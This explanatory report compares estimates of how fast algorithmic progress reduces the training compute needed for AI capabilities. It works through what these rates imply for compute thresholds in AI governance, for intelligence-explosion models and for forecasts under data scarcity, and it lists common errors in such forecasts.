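The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a group of experts, gives a range of 2- to 6-fold a year for algorithmic progress. It cites a 2024 study, and the range is close to the interval that Ho and colleagues published that year for pre-training, the main stage of training on large amounts of text. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho has since guessed 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. His guess includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length.

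| Source | What it measures | Factor per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Training compute for image classifiers | 2.5 | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training compute for language models | 2.7 | 8 months |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Training efficiency, from a 2024 study | 2 to 6 | 5 to 12 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute for a level of capability across benchmarks | 6 | 5 months |
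| Epoch AI essay | One researcher's guess for all training compute | 10 | 4 months |
| MIRI | Least training compute to reach an existing score | 16 to 60 | 2 to 3 months |

Some forecasts use a slower rate than the estimates they cite. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the sixfold figure and reports that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. Multiplying the two gives 24-fold annual growth in effective compute, but the paper uses a "conservative" tenfold. That implies a factor of 2.5 for algorithms, the same as the 2022 vision estimate. Over three years, tenfold annual growth compounds to 1,000-fold, while 24-fold compounds to roughly 14,000-fold.

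### Reaching an old capability and improving the frontier

Scher distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the contribution of better algorithms to the most capable models. Hernandez and Brown measured catch-up progress by training later networks to AlexNet's accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula comes closer to measuring frontier progress, because it estimates how much the methods of 2012 would have gained from far more compute.

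Catch-up can be faster because developers can use a capable model to train others with less compute. In distillation, a small model is trained on a larger model's outputs. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of its larger teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Distillation therefore reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but it doesn't show how to train a model better than the teacher. Later developers also know that the capability is achievable, and they may know which methods worked.

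The first model to reach a score may also have used an unusually large amount of compute. Grok 3 was the first model in Scher's data to score 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less compute. Algorithms can't have improved that much in a week. A commenter on the forum version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the whole result. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16-fold per year and the weighted average fell to 44-fold. The commenter withdrew that objection but still thought the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and newer models use more compute when answering.

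Scher and the commenter both made forecasts that can be checked. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index after an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher predicted that within a year some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP (80% interval: 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴). The commenter predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP (6 × 10²² to 10²⁴). The year has passed, but a fair check requires scores from a comparable version of the index, and Scher expected its mix of benchmarks to change.

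Catch-up progress isn't necessarily faster than frontier progress. Scher points out that if extra compute brings rapidly diminishing returns at the frontier, better algorithms there could be worth a very large multiple of compute. Forecasting how soon smaller developers will match today's best model requires a catch-up rate, while forecasting the best model of 2029 requires a frontier rate. The evidence for the frontier rate is weaker because it depends on how old methods would have performed at scales nobody tried.

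### A capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today

Suppose training a model with some capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP today. The first three rows below use the 2022 vision estimate and the ends of its 95% interval, which came from refitting the formula to resampled data. The last two use the slowest and fastest rates for language models cited in a 2026 paper on AI governance, which is discussed below.

| Rate of progress | Reduction over three years | Compute needed after three years | Time for a tenfold reduction |
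|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 25 months | 2.7-fold | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6.9 years |
| Halving every 9 months | 16-fold | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.5 years |
| Halving every 4 months | 512-fold | 2 × 10²² FLOP | 13 months |
| 3-fold a year | 27-fold | 4 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.1 years |
| 60-fold a year | 216,000-fold | 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 7 months |

The last row is hard to believe because it would mean reproducing one of today's more expensive models with about a hundred times AlexNet's compute. The rate held for two years of rapid catch-up but may not hold for another three. Scher's forecast covers only one year and uses a lower rate.

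To judge how likely each outcome is, a forecaster needs a distribution over rates, which the first three rows don't give. Epoch AI's forecasting tool has one, with a rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year and an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775. Over three years, this gives a reduction of 1.2 orders of magnitude, with an interval of 0.73 to 2.3. The compute needed is then about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80% interval of 5 × 10²² to 2 × 10²⁴. The tool widens the interval further by multiplying the vision rate by an uncertain factor, because progress in other kinds of AI may be faster or slower.

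The safest way to combine forecasts based on different halving times is to average them on a logarithmic scale or report the median. Suppose a task needs 10²⁵ FLOP today, and halving times of 4, 9 and 25 months are equally likely. The average amount of compute needed after three years would be 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing 10²⁵ by the average reduction would instead give 6 × 10²² FLOP, about 25 times less. The results differ because the 25-month case dominates the average compute, while the 4-month case dominates the average reduction.

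### What happens to a compute threshold

Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets stricter requirements above 10²⁵ FLOP. *Thomson* (2026) puts the training of its larger model at 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. A capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would need only that much compute after 18 months if compute requirements halve every 4 months, after 3.3 years if they halve every 9 months, and after about 9 years if they halve every 25 months. A model with that capability could then be trained without triggering the stricter requirements.

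*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers how governments could halt the development of dangerous AI through an agreement that bans training above a compute threshold and moves large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. It cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. As algorithms improve, governments must lower the threshold, and developers become able to train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor. Barnett expects compute-based rules would eventually fail, for example if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

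How soon that happens depends heavily on the rate. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, four ban training above a limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The strictest also regulates training above 10²² FLOP. A capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² FLOP after about four years if compute requirements fall 3-fold a year, but after little more than one year if they fall 60-fold a year.

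The fastest estimates probably overstate the danger under such an agreement. Scher measured progress while developers could learn from larger models that already had the capability. If an agreement prevented anyone from training the first dangerous model, there would be no such model to distil. Barnett's plan would also restrict research on better algorithms, and that would slow progress if governments could enforce the restriction. These estimates apply more directly once a dangerous model exists and others can learn from its outputs.

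*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. Regulators would then not need to forecast how fast compute requirements fall, but they would always react late. With yearly reviews, the compute needed for a capability could fall 2.5-fold between reviews if it halves every nine months, or 8-fold if it halves every four.

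### The vision estimate in a model of self-sustaining progress

The 2022 vision estimate still appears in forecasts about much more advanced AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate indefinitely with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In the model, this requires AI to take over research tasks quickly enough and to become efficient quickly enough at the tasks it already performs, and neither improvement can replace the other.

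The efficiency condition compares two growth rates:

efficiency returns = growth of AI efficiency / growth of research input

If the ratio is above 1, each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles the efficiency of AI researchers, which helps produce the next doubling. Tadepalli measures research input by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which grows at a log rate of about 0.86 a year. He combines four estimates of efficiency, and the last column shows the ratio each would give alone.

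| Source of the efficiency estimate | Log rate per year | Weight | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling prices for running open language models, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Pre-training of language models | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Language-model improvements that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |
| Image classifiers, 2022 | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| **Combined** | **0.92** | | **1.07** |

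The combined ratio is just above 1, while the corresponding ratio for taking over tasks is 3.45. When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases, though he cautions that this isn't the probability of such an explosion. Learning the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

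The vision figure is a poor match for efficiency in the model, which means how much research work an AI system does per unit of compute while running. The vision figure concerns training, and its data end in 2022. Tadepalli acknowledges that none of the four sources measures exactly the right quantity. He includes the training estimates because they span about a decade and measure compute in operations, whereas the price data cover a short period and few models.

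Removing the vision estimate and scaling up the other weights would leave the average at 0.92, because the vision estimate happens to have the same value. The spread of the distribution would hardly change either. The vision estimate is therefore a reasonable comparison, but because it measures something else, its agreement with the average shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

The treatment of scale matters much more. Without the estimate of 0.09, the combined rate would be 1.08 and the efficiency returns 1.26. But the model holds the number of chips fixed, so gains that came from larger training runs might not continue, which is a good reason to give the 0.09 estimate more weight. That estimate may be too low, however, because it excludes everything the transformer contributed, including its advantage at small scale. Forethought's estimate of a 13-month halving time at constant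 compute corresponds to a log rate of 0.64, which would give efficiency returns of 0.74, too low for self-sustaining acceleration.

Tadepalli's simulation also leaves out most of the disagreement between its sources, because it sets the width of the distribution by averaging the uncertainty within each source. The resulting 95% range is 0.42 to 2.02, so the simulation almost never draws a rate near 0.09, even though one of its four sources gives that value. Efficiency's true share of the uncertainty may well be higher than 45%.

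### When data is scarce

A halving time for compute can mislead a forecaster if developers run short of data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year and training datasets about 2.5-fold. It also says that experts disagree about whether a shortage of high-quality data will slow progress.

In this invented example, a model has an error of 25%, with 5 points from limited compute and 20 from limited data. The dataset can't grow, and both exponents in the two-multiplier formula are 0.15. Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, or 16-fold over three years. The table shows the error after three years if that gain applies entirely to compute or entirely to data.

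| What the better algorithms save | Error after three years, same compute | Error after three years, compute growing fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 23.3% | 21.6% |
| Data | 18.2% | 15.6% |

With growing compute, the developer reaches an error of 20% after about 17 months if algorithmic progress saves data, but never if it saves only compute, however fast compute requirements halve.

Most of the savings in vision were in compute, which implies slower progress when data is scarce than the nine-month halving time alone suggests. The language result seems to imply the opposite, but its split between compute and data is too uncertain to rely on. The experiments with a fixed amount of text are a better guide for a developer who is running out of text, although they give no yearly rate.

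### Errors to avoid

A forecast based only on the central value can look far more precise than it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a rate of about 3-fold a year and calculates that a model requiring 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would require about 1,000 in 2024. Across the 5-to-14-month interval for the halving time in language models, the answer ranges from about 360 to 3,000 chips. At the low end, inspectors looking for clusters of 1,000 chips would miss smaller clusters that could train the model.

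The cost of training a model is also easy to confuse with the cost of using it. One of the three similar halving times in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* comes from the price of running models, not from training. The two costs can move in opposite directions. Scher compared two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was more capable and took about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to use because it generated many more tokens per answer. Developers can also train a small model for longer to make it cheaper to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that one to two orders of magnitude of extra training compute can save about one order of magnitude when running the model.

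Tadepalli reports that the price of a fixed capability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, but these figures include cheaper chips and changes in what companies charge. His main source attributes about 3-fold a year to algorithms, an estimate that adjusts for hardware and covers only open models.

Finally, a rate may not hold far outside the scale at which researchers measured it. The 10²⁵ FLOP example applies a vision rate to a training run with about 20 million times AlexNet's compute. Ho and colleagues warn that even among language models, compute requirements might fall faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but they didn't have enough data to test this.
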